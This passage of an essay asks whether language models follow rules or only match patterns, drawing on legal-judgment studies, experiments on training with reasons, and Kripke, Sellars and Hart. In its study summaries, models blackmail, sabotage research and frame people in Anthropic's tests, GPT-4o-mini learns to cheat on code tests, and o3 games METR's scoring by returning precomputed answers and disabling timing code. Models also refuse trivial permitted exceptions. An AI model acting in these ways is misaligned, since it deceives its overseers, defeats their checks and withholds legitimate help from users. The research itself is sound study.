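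| Purushothama and colleagues | The form of a question about unclear words | Often changed their answers |

The purpose of a law against war crimes gives a judge no reason to acquit someone for being likable. GPT-4o ignored sympathy for the defendant, and a system that responded perfectly to what rules are for could do the same. *Judge AI* is therefore evidence that GPT-4o's legal decisions were stable when a legally irrelevant detail changed. It doesn't show whether the model would have detected that a law was failing to achieve its purpose.

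The Georgetown study, by Purushothama and colleagues, also differs in using cases from what Hart called the penumbra of a rule, where it is unclear what the words cover. Nunes and colleagues mostly used cases from the core. A guide dog is clearly a dog and a parrot is clearly not, so models only had to decide how much that mattered. A model could plausibly give consistent answers about dogs but not about landscaping, as many people would. Nunes and colleagues also measured effects over thousands of answers, which can be stable even if many individual answers change.

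*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) may conflict with this. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, using about 50,000 decisions from six experiments. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law, whereas people balanced the two. Asking models to consider sympathy or to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, but still much more rigid than people.

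In the restaurant case, the models followed neither the text alone nor the purpose alone, which suggests that they sometimes balance competing considerations. One possible reason the two studies' results differ is that Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule without saying what should determine the answer, while Katz and Zamir's instructions may have settled that for the models. Another is that justice in a particular case is broader than a rule's purpose, since a rule can achieve its purpose and still be unfair to someone.

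It also matters whether a model is asked if a rule was broken or what to do about it. Someone might think that a diner with a guide dog has technically broken the rule and that the waiter should still let them stay. A model might find no violation in one conversation yet refuse to make an exception in another.

### Finding the purpose by matching words

A critic could accept all of these results and say that noticing a purpose is just more pattern completion. The cases in these experiments make this easy to believe. The description told the models that the restaurant rule was meant to stop noisy pets disturbing customers, so they didn't have to work out its purpose. A system could get the right answer by noticing that "squawking", the word used to describe the parrot, is close in meaning to "noisy".

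This would not quite be surface matching, because noise is relevant to the purpose. But a system that relied on words about noise could be wrong about a silent parrot named Squawk. A better test would keep the sign and the diners the same and change the reason for the rule. If the owner had banned dogs because a cook is allergic to them, the quiet guide dog would violate the purpose as well as the text, and the squawking parrot would violate neither. A system that had only learned that restaurants welcome guide dogs would still excuse the guide dog, while one that used the purpose would change its answers about both animals. Nunes and colleagues gave each rule only one purpose, so their results can't distinguish these two systems.

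If a model passed this test, the critic could still say that it had completed an abstract pattern relating the aims of rules to the cases they cover. That possibility is a reason to vary the purpose as well as the wording. But the same might be true of people, who responded strongly to purpose when they had only four seconds, which looks more like recognizing something than deriving it. So the objection doesn't give a reason to think that models and people differ in kind.

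### How much weight purpose should get

Giving more weight to a rule's purpose does not necessarily make a model more principled. The waiter who refuses whoever seems likely to be noisy has stopped following the sign, and may not serve the owner any better. Suppose that 5 of every 100 dogs that come to the restaurant are quiet, and that a waiter who tries to pick them out misjudges 10 dogs in 100. A waiter who followed the sign would refuse all 100 and be wrong about only the 5 quiet ones. If refusing a quiet dog is as bad as admitting a noisy one, judging each dog by whether it seems noisy is better only when the waiter's error rate is lower than the share of dogs that are quiet.

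One of the usual arguments for having rules also applies to models. A model that often misjudges what a rule is for, or that people can easily talk into a convenient interpretation, might serve the rule's purpose better by following the text. Predictability matters too, because diners can decide where to eat more easily if they know what the sign means. But the text loses this advantage when exceptions are common or easy to recognize. A guide dog in a harness is easy to recognize, which is a good reason to let the waiter make an exception for it.

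Copying the weight people give to a rule's purpose won't solve the problem, because that weight changes when people have to hurry. A model can also agree with people's answers without responding to the same things. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". They then emphasized the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family members. Each change generally made models more likely to break the rule, often by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most models reacted most strongly to the benefits, while people in a small survey reacted most strongly to family. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers in the same cases as people did.

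A model that became more willing to smuggle medicine for a relative than for a stranger would be more like people in this respect. But whether it would apply the rule against smuggling better depends on whether the reasons for the rule have anything to do with family.

Evidence that a system is sensitive to purpose should therefore come from what changes its answers, not from how often it sides with the purpose or with people. If two cases differ only in whether they violate the rule's purpose, the system should be more inclined to say that someone broke the rule in the case that does. The same should hold for cases that differ only in whether they violate the text. Nunes and colleagues have shown this for a few familiar rules. The system's view of which cases violate the purpose should also change when the reason for the rule changes, but this has not yet been tested. Features that are irrelevant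 to both the text and the purpose should have no effect. GPT-4o passed this test with the likable defendant, but several models failed it when told to hurry.

A system should also change how much weight it gives to purpose when there is a good reason to. If the owner tells the staff to follow the sign to the letter, a waiter should refuse the guide dog and seat the parrot. Katz and Zamir's models do something similar when told to follow the law, which is a virtue if whoever gave the instruction meant it to override everything else. But the waiter should still be able to tell the owner that following the sign to the letter means turning away the wrong diners.

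## Whether teaching the reason for a rule changes how it generalizes

Suppose the restaurant owner trains two new waiters on the same twenty parties. He tells both whom to refuse and whom to seat, but he tells only the second waiter that barking disturbs the customers, so only the second has a principle as well as a rule. If having a principle makes a functional difference, the second waiter should do better with parties unlike the twenty, such as the one with the squawking parrot. If both waiters only match new parties to old ones, the reason should make little difference, because it changes neither the parties nor the verdicts.

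Researchers can test this in language models by training one copy of a model on correct actions and another on correct actions with reasons. The result has practical importance for AI companies such as Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude gives reasons as well as rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) infers that a model trained to use judgment should, in principle, cope better with changing circumstances. Two studies from spring 2026 reported that training with reasons generalizes further than training on actions alone. Later studies found smaller effects or none.

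### One cent over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people in the United States to make decisions under ten policies. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has told you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs $10.01, $10.25, $11, $15, $20 or $25. The other policies also had six levels of exception. Each person saw one level of each policy, answered yes or no, and explained the answer. At $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy the flour. Most people would also deliver a pizza a hundredth of a mile outside the delivery area, but 90.6% refused when the customer lived 15 miles outside it.

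Thirteen language models, all now more than a year old, mostly refused to make exceptions of any size. When told to use virtue ethics, GPT-4o called paying an extra cent "a minor breach of integrity". Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step made its answers only slightly more like people's.

The researchers then trained copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers, with a separate copy for each policy. Some copies learned from only a "yes" or "no", called a label. Others learned from the label followed by the person's explanation, such as "They received damaged goods" for a customer returning a torn shirt. The tests counted only the first word of a model's answer, so a model couldn't improve its answer by writing out its reasoning first. Any benefit from explanations therefore had to come from the training.

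The researchers measured how far a model's refusal rate was from people's. For example, if 8% of people refuse to buy the flour and a model always refuses, the distance is 92 points. The average distances were:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Labels | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Labels and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Labels and explanations, tested on new policies | 23.6 | 15.8 |

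GPT-4o did much better with explanations, although it received only 50 of them per policy, compared with 303 labels. OpenAI's platform rejected some of the training data, so these two figures also cover partly different policies. But Gemini, which received 303 of each, matched people slightly better with labels alone. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were "critical for alignment", which is true of GPT-4o at most. Their suggestion that more labels can make up for missing explanations doesn't explain the difference between the models, because both had 303 labels per policy.

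The two middle rows of the table don't test generalization, because the models answered the same six questions about each policy that they had seen in training. The 303 labels amount to about 50 people's answers to each question, which is all a model needs to match people's refusal rates. GPT-4o's poor result with labels therefore suggests that the training made poor use of them, perhaps because there was so little text. The answers with explanations averaged about 18 words, so 50 of them gave GPT-4o about 900 words to learn from, compared with 303 words from the 303 labels.

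The last row does test generalization, since each copy faced nine policies that were not in its training. After training, GPT-4o's decisions on these policies were much closer to people's than they had been before. Its refusals still depended on the size of the exception in roughly the way people's did, so it had not simply learned to say yes more often. The most important comparison is with copies trained on labels, but DiSorbo and colleagues give no figures for how those copies handled new policies. They do say that Gemini's training on labels carried over to new policies too, which would count against the prediction.

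It is also odd that Gemini did better on new policies than on the ones in its training, but averaging may explain this. If the researchers averaged the refusal rates of several copies before comparing them with people's, copies that refused too often would have offset copies that refused too rarely.

### Reasons for behaving well

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied more serious misconduct. In its tests, a model works at an invented company and has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

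The Anthropic researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well. They then generated a new set of good responses by instructing the model to think carefully about the role of AI, be open, and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training, but the new responses still contained more reasoning about ethics.

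In another set of training data, users faced the ethical dilemmas and the assistant only gave advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asked whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without a person's approval. The assistant explained what was at stake on each side and said the people responsible for the grid should choose the threshold.

| Training data | Misconduct in tests |
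|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests. This is hard to explain by surface matching, because the advice resembled the tests much less. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader, automated assessment of conduct.

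Training on test-like scenarios seems to have had narrower effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

In one test, Sonnet 4 was also much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the name has nothing to do with whether sabotage is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues think the new name detached the model from the character it had learned in safety training, so it fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. If so, the model had learned something closer to "Claude doesn't sabotage research" than "sabotaging research is wrong". It might also have taken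 the new name as a request to play a different character. The researchers measured this before the new training, so the result doesn't show whether teaching reasons would solve the problem. However, a related gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which gave somewhat different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think".

The researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, to change how it predicted AIs in general would behave. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers used stories partly because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. But Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

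### What changed along with the reasons

Reasons may not be what reduced misconduct from 15% to 3%, because the responses in the two sets of test-like scenarios also differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues print an example of each. The response written without the special instruction does give a reason for not sabotaging a rival system, which is that it "would compromise my integrity". The one written with the instruction discusses ethics at more length, but it also says the AI will document the problem, say openly that managers are using a flawed measure, and go through the proper channels. The training therefore compared less ethical reasoning with more, and the responses with more reasoning may also have shown better alternatives to cheating. A model that learned those alternatives might cheat less whether or not it learned why cheating is wrong.

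The quality of the advice also varied. Claude drafted the advice with instructions to follow the constitution, then reread each draft alongside the relevant section and rewrote it. Skipping the rewrite raised the misconduct rate from about 1% to 19%. The first drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably gave reasons, so giving reasons was not enough to reach the lower rate. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both.

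Longer responses also give a model more text to learn from. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with 8,000 conversations in every set and got similar results, but sets with equal numbers of conversations can still contain different amounts of text. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of extra text more directly in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They trained copies of a small model to rate conversations for qualities such as how natural they sounded. Some copies learned from the correct scores alone, some from the scores with explanations, and others from the scores followed by random words.

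Words drawn at random from the whole collection of explanations improved naturalness ratings a little under half as much as real explanations did. Random words from a dictionary helped much less. So some of the benefit came from seeing relevant vocabulary, but real explanations helped more than vocabulary alone. Rating conversations differs from applying a rule, and the size of the effect could be quite different for blackmail. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) used a similar control, replacing explanations with uninformative text of the same length, and real explanations again gave the best results.

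Reasons can also add information about new cases. "No dogs, because barking disturbs the customers" gives a waiter a good idea of what to do about parrots and portable radios. He can infer that a barking dog and a squawking parrot are interchangeable for the owner's purpose. This extends the coverage of his training, meaning the set of new cases he can get right by swapping parts. Someone who thinks that models only match patterns could therefore also predict that explanations will help. Extending a rule to new cases is a large part of what reasons are for, so the added information isn't simply a flaw in the experiments. But it leaves open whether a reason does anything that a longer list of examples would not.

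Some evidence suggests that the reasoning in training responses affects what a model learns, even when the final answers are equally good. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers encouraged GPT-4o-mini to cheat on programming problems, for instance by writing code that would pass a faulty test without solving the problem. They discarded every response that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, without the encouragement. GPT-4o-mini then cheated more than before. About half of the honest responses mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and a third stated an intention to pass them, so training on these responses may have taught the model to think about the tests.

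This reverses the result with Claude, because here bad reasoning went with good actions. But writing about the tests is also a behavior, and we would expect training to make it more common. Readers of the experiment suggested training another copy on the answers alone, and rewriting the reasoning to see whether the effect disappeared. Until someone runs these experiments, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the content of the reasoning.

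### How to isolate the reason

A better comparison would adapt the earlier test with the allergic cook and give two groups of models different reasons for the same verdicts. Suppose all the models learn from examples in which the restaurant refuses noisy dogs and seats diners without animals. In one group's examples, the reason is that noise disturbs the customers. In the other's, it is the cook's allergy to dogs. The explanations are equally long and equally well written. The researchers then test all the models on animals that weren't in the examples:

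| Party | If the reason is noise | If the reason is an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy dog (in training) | Refuse | Refuse |
| No animal (in training) | Seat | Seat |
| Quiet guide dog (new) | Seat | Refuse |
| Squawking parrot (new) | Refuse | Seat |

If the groups differ as the table predicts, the difference can't be due to the verdicts or to the length or quality of the text, because these are the same in both groups. The models should give their verdict before any explanation, as in the experiment with flour, so that they can't work out the answer as they write. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) suggests a further control, in which two models write explanations, but training corrects one only on its answers and the other also on the wording of its explanations.

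The researchers could check whether a reason does more than extra examples by training a third group of models on verdicts about guide dogs and parrots, without reasons. They would then test all the models on a case absent from the training data, such as a child with a toy trumpet. If the models taught the reason about noise refused the child more reliably than the third group did, the reason would have helped them generalize more than examples of its implications did.

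Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came close to the first part of this design in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter, which favors qualified crews that have had little work. Others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew, and a control group read unrelated text. All the models then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the crew favored by the charter was always the cheapest. Like the new waiter's week of barking dogs on leads, these examples didn't show which aim to adopt.

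The documents made a large difference in tests where following the charter and choosing by price led to different crews. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after reading about the charter, 37% after reading unrelated text, and 5% after reading about cheap crews. So what a model reads about the aim of a practice can determine how it generalizes from the same examples.

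However, about half of the documents contained worked examples. When Baines and colleagues removed these in a test on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the gap between the model given documents about the charter and the one given documents about cheap crews shrank from 53 percentage points to 23. Description alone still had an effect, but more than half of the gap depended on the examples. The documents also mostly explained what the charter required, not why anyone should want it, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing a rule more than the effect of knowing its reason.

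A few well-chosen examples were also very effective. Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model, chose the charter's crew 75% of the time after reading about the charter. A copy that had read only unrelated text reached 85% when 164 of its 8,192 examples showed the clerk choosing the charter's crew over a cheaper one. This fits Tenenbaum's account, in which people learn more from one example that separates two hypotheses than from many that fit both. The new waiter might not have needed to hear the reason if he had seen the restaurant refuse one dog without a lead.

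### Less encouraging results

Kutasov and colleagues called on other laboratories to replicate their work. Later studies have used different models and methods, so none is an exact replication, but some are directly relevant to whether teaching reasons helps.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three versions of the same five rules, which included being honest, avoiding harm, preferring certain cheeses and favoring America. The first version gave no reasons. In the second, the reason for following the rules was that the model's constitution assigned them. The third used the rule about favoring America to justify the other four. For example, the reason to avoid harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

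The models learned these reasons well enough to repeat them. When asked to justify a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the American reasons cited benefits to America. But all three models behaved similarly in tests of honesty and harmful conduct, and they remained similar after further training that rewarded them for breaking their rules.

Khursheed and colleagues tested one fairly small model and trained each version only once, so they could have missed a modest effect. The reasons they used may also have been the wrong kind, because reasons may help only when they settle cases that the rule leaves open. Knowing that harm would damage trust in American AI does little to help a model decide whether a borderline request is harmful. A waiter who knows that the owner dislikes noise, by contrast, can work out what to do with both the parrot and the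 guide dog. Khursheed and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Li and colleagues, which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them.

Baines and colleagues found that descriptions carried over only weakly to rules that the model had never practiced. They trained models on decisions that depended on five of the charter's seven clauses, while the other two appeared only in the documents. When one of those two clauses decided the case, GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had not read about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was even smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also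 found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when models later learned to reason, and that the documents brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

Training can also have broad effects without using documents to teach the model reasons. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. It then did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model trained for just as long on ordinary data. When the conversations were only about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health.

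This weakens an inference from the experiments on Claude, because broad improvement alone can't show that a model learned from reasons. But it doesn't show that actions alone are enough to produce that improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the ability to explain one's thinking, among other traits, and a good reply about someone's health usually includes reasons. As with the two sets of responses for Claude, it is hard to find examples of good conduct in conversation that contain no reasons.

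Even when text about a rule changes a model's behavior, the change can be easy to undo. Baines and colleagues repeated the training of the GLM-4.5-Air model that chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, but changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor the cheapest crew. The resulting model chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation were still as accurate about the charter as before, and about as likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit.

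A model can also predict well without being able to explain its predictions. *TLRD* (2026) describes models trained only on the right answers to questions about tables of data. These models made some predictions that were competitive with those of models trained on explanations, but they almost completely lost the ability to explain their predictions. In the restaurant, a waiter who can explain the owner's reasons very well might still seat the barking dog, and another might turn away the right diners without being able to say why.

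## Being guided by a rule and correcting one's own mistakes

Some philosophers think the real difference between applying a rule and matching patterns is that following a rule means being subject to a standard one can fail to meet. A waiter who knows the rule "No dogs permitted" makes a mistake if he seats a terrier, but when a planet strays from its predicted orbit, the mistake is the astronomers'. These philosophers have to explain what makes a particular standard the waiter's own, when everything he has done so far also fits other rules.

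### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned this question into a puzzle about addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A skeptic objects that if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have, you should say 5, because what you used to mean by "plus" was "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

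x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 and 12 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The two functions give the same answer for every sum you've done, so your past sums can't show which one you meant. The skeptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and that your memory is sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the skeptic is asking what fact about you made it true that you meant addition. If there is no such fact, nothing in your past makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one.

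You might answer that you had a method for adding two numbers, which was to count out two piles of marbles, push them together and count them all. But perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which gives a different result for large piles. To rule that out, you would need a further rule for applying "count", which leads back to the regress of rules for applying rules.

Quus is so complicated that Tenenbaum's model of the number game would give it a tiny prior probability, as it does "powers of two, except 4 and 32". That gives an observer good reason to bet that you meant addition, but it doesn't answer the skeptic, who is asking what would make the bet right.

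### Dispositions

A popular answer is that you were disposed to say 125, meaning that you would have said it if someone had asked you last year. Similarly, a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because it would break if you dropped it. Kripke raised three objections to this answer.

One problem is that your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. Your dispositions therefore fit both addition and "skaddition", which matches addition except that it gives 5 whenever the numbers are too large for you to handle.

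People are also disposed to make mistakes. Imagine someone who always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say that this person is trying to add and getting it wrong. But if what people mean is whatever they are disposed to do, this person is following some other rule perfectly. By the same reasoning, the algebra students misled by spacing would have made no mistakes, and would have been correctly applying a rule about gaps.

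Kripke thought the most important objection was that a disposition determines only what you will say. If you meant addition, you should say 125, even if you are tired and say 115.

Defenders of dispositions reply that we should consider what people would do in ideal conditions. Salt is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated with salt. Similarly, you can be disposed to give the sum even if carelessness or death would stop you. Kripke answered that nobody knows what you would say if your brain were large enough for enormous numbers, since the change might drive you mad. If we stipulate that you would carry out your intention to add, we assume what we were trying to explain. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, accepts that ideal conditions may solve the problems of finiteness and mistakes, but doubts that they explain why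 you should give the sum, since we don't say that salt has done something wrong when it fails to dissolve.

Other philosophers hold that the fact that a person means addition is basic and doesn't consist of other facts. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves unclear how a state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many cases. Crispin Wright replied that ordinary intentions do this all the time. A landowner can intend to prosecute all trespassers, however many there are, without having thought of any of them individually. This makes the basic fact less mysterious, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a particular person or machine has the intention.

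Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, does not require such a fact. We may say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough, and correction by other people makes being right different from feeling right. Someone who had lived alone on an island since birth would have no such check. Simon Blackburn objected that a community has the same problem, because its dispositions are also finite and whatever seems right to the whole community would be right. An islander could also check today's use of a word against last year's.

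### The same problem for machines

These arguments apply to anything that does sums, whatever it is made of. A language model is trained on finitely many sums, and infinitely many rules fit them. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) infer in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that a high test score can't by itself show that a model has learned a rule, even if the test uses unfamiliar material. They also report that models added almost perfectly when the numbers were no longer than those in training, but that their accuracy collapsed when the numbers were longer.

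The collapse suggests that these models had learned something narrower than addition, or couldn't carry out the method on long numbers. It doesn't support Kripke's argument, because his skeptic would raise the same doubt about a model that got every sum right. Barman and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can replace the quantities in a word problem with variables and apply the resulting formula to new numbers. This test would reveal more than a single score, but would still produce a finite set of answers.

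They do see one difference between people and models. Other people continually hold a speaker to a rule, while a model taking a test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". But this difference is limited to tests, because elsewhere users tell models that they are wrong and developers retrain them. If correction by a community supplies the standard, models get plenty of it. It then matters whether models only undergo correction, as a clock does when someone resets it, or also hold themselves to the standard.

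Ginsborg's solution to the puzzle starts from this kind of difference. A child who has learned to count by twos from listening to others says "42" after "40". She may be unable to state a rule, or even to say what 40 plus 2 is, but if someone suggests 43, she insists that 42 comes next. A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees green things, and it may have the same disposition as a child who has learned to do so. On Ginsborg's account, only the child takes her answer to be appropriate. This attitude doesn't explain why she gives the answer, so it shows in how she responds to a challenge rather than in her counting.

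### Pattern-governed behavior

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished obeying a rule from what he called pattern-governed behavior. By his 1974 definition, which Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, pattern-governed behavior follows a pattern because training has strengthened the tendency to behave that way and weakened the tendency to do otherwise. The agent doesn't intend to produce the pattern, whereas someone who obeys a rule intends to do what the rule requires.

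Feedback training fits the definition of pattern-governed behavior very well, since developers have a standard in mind and training strengthens whatever the raters prefer. But a small child's speech fits the definition too. In Sellars's account, adults who already obey the rules of a language train the child, who eventually learns to obey them as well. So learning by reinforcement doesn't settle whether a system can obey rules now. Suppose the restaurant's owner tells a model, "From today, no umbrellas at the table", and the model enforces the rule immediately. Nobody had trained it to refuse umbrellas, but its developers had trained it to follow instructions, so a critic could say that following instructions is itself the pattern.

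Philosophers disagree about whether such training makes a model a participant in a practice governed by norms. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gubelmann thinks it does, but argues that a model can respond to feedback and approximate the way people use words while still being only a tool that they use. *Asymmetric Communication* likewise attributes the rule-following to the human reader, who interprets a model's sentences as moves in a conversation. If nothing a model did could ever make it a participant, this would be a difference in status, like the one between a referee and a fan who knows the rules equally well, and would give us no reason to expect the model to behave differently.

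### Accepting a rule

Hart drew a similar distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Most people in a town may drink coffee at breakfast, but nobody criticizes those who don't. People do treat a rule that men must take off their hats in church as a standard. Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that Hart's "internal point of view" is this attitude of accepting a rule. People who have it intend to follow the rule, criticize those who break it, regard such criticism as legitimate, and use words like "ought" and "wrong". Someone who obeys the law only to avoid punishment lacks this attitude.

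Accepting a rule in Hart's sense doesn't require thinking that it is morally good. A judge may accept the law for the sake of a salary, and other people may accept a rule because everyone else does. Hart's standard is therefore easier for a trained model to meet than Parsons's, which requires that conforming satisfy one's own motivations. The fact that rewards made the model conform doesn't rule out acceptance in Hart's sense.

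Language models also criticize rule-breakers fluently and use the word "ought" with ease, but this is weak evidence that they accept any rule, since producing text is what they do. The evidence would be stronger if a rule guided how a model carried out a task and the model criticized itself for breaking it.

### When a rule guides behavior

In *Understanding "Rules"*, Hahn and Chater (1998) call behavior rule-guided when the agent has a representation of the rule and that representation helps to cause the behavior. Suppose one driver stops at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations, while another, who has never heard of them, stops to admire the color. The rule describes what both drivers do, but it guides only the first, because only her knowledge of the rule helps to make her stop.

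We can't see the representation, so Hahn and Chater suggest asking whether the best available theory of the agent includes it. Any evidence may count, including how fast the agent learns and which mistakes it makes.

Hahn and Chater doubted that the standard networks of the 1990s were guided by rules. Systems that use stored rules can be told a new fact, combine it with what they already know, and apply it to very different cases. Networks at that time learned gradually from experience and generalized best to similar cases, so calling their weights "rules" would have suggested abilities they lacked.

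Current language models have some of the abilities that those networks lacked, at least for rules in their instructions. A model that reads "No umbrellas at the table" can apply the rule at once, and would probably stop if the owner deleted it. The best theory of the model's behavior would surely mention that sentence. Norms that a model acquired in training are harder to classify. A model may be able to state a norm against deception and may usually be honest, but training could have produced the statement and the honesty separately. If so, the statement would describe the model's behavior without guiding it.

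### What can be tested

These accounts suggest several things to look for. Suppose a waiter who knows the rule has seated a terrier and a poodle because they were small enough to carry.

1. He notices, without anyone pointing it out, that he has misapplied the rule to the terrier.
2. He treats this as a mistake. He doesn't just say sorry whenever someone complains, and he stands by his decision if a customer objects to a correct one.
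3. He corrects related cases, so he goes back to the poodle too.
4. The rule he states controls what he does next. He refuses the next small dog, and if the sign changes, so does his behavior.

Kripke's skeptic would say these are only more dispositions. That is true, but they are functional differences, and two waiters who gave the same verdicts all week could still differ in all of them. The third test could also help with the person who says 6 + 5 is 10. If correcting that answer leads them to fix 6 + 6 and 6 + 7 as well, we have better reason to think they were trying to add.

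### Noticing one's own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the first ability in 14 open models that had no special training in extended reasoning. Tsui put an error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy is lower when the error is in the model's answer than when it is in the user's message. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%.

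The models evidently could correct many of the errors they left uncorrected. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Tsui thinks the cause is training data. In typical datasets for training ordinary chatbots, more than half the responses contained no words like "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for an explanation in how an error's influence spreads through the network as the model writes.

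An important limitation of the experiment is that the models hadn't made these mistakes themselves. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So a model that overlooked its own mistake usually overlooked it in a user's message too, perhaps because it lacked the relevant knowledge. A user who writes "1 + 1 = 3" is also inviting a reply, whereas a model that has just written it may treat the answer as finished.

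Prompting a model with "Wait" is rather like telling a student to check the last line. It shows that a model can apply a standard to its own work, though it may need a prompt. But Tsui scored only whether the model reached the right answer to the same problem. A model that had learned to reverse itself after "Wait" would do well on planted errors, so a full test should also interrupt correct answers with "Wait". It should then give the model similar problems without the prompt, to see whether the correction lasts.

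### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A model can recognize that an action breaks a rule and take it anyway. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, gave OpenAI's o3 automatically scored programming tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task that required a fast program. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered no 10 times out of 10.

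On another task, METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, but these made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. Cheating occurred in 0.7% of runs in METR's larger collection of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common in a second collection, where the model could often see exactly how the software would score it.

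When asked afterward, o3 could judge the plan, but it may not have made that judgment while it was working. METR acknowledges that o3 may also have treated the tasks as a game in which clever exploits were allowed, and on some tasks o3 said that its exploits were what the user wanted. But the added instructions make it hard to believe that it never considered the rule. By Hahn and Chater's standard, o3 could represent the rule against cheating, but on that task the rule did little to control its behavior. In Hart's terms, o3 was willing to criticize the conduct but not to conform to the rule. Even when o3 was honest, the rule may not have been the reason.

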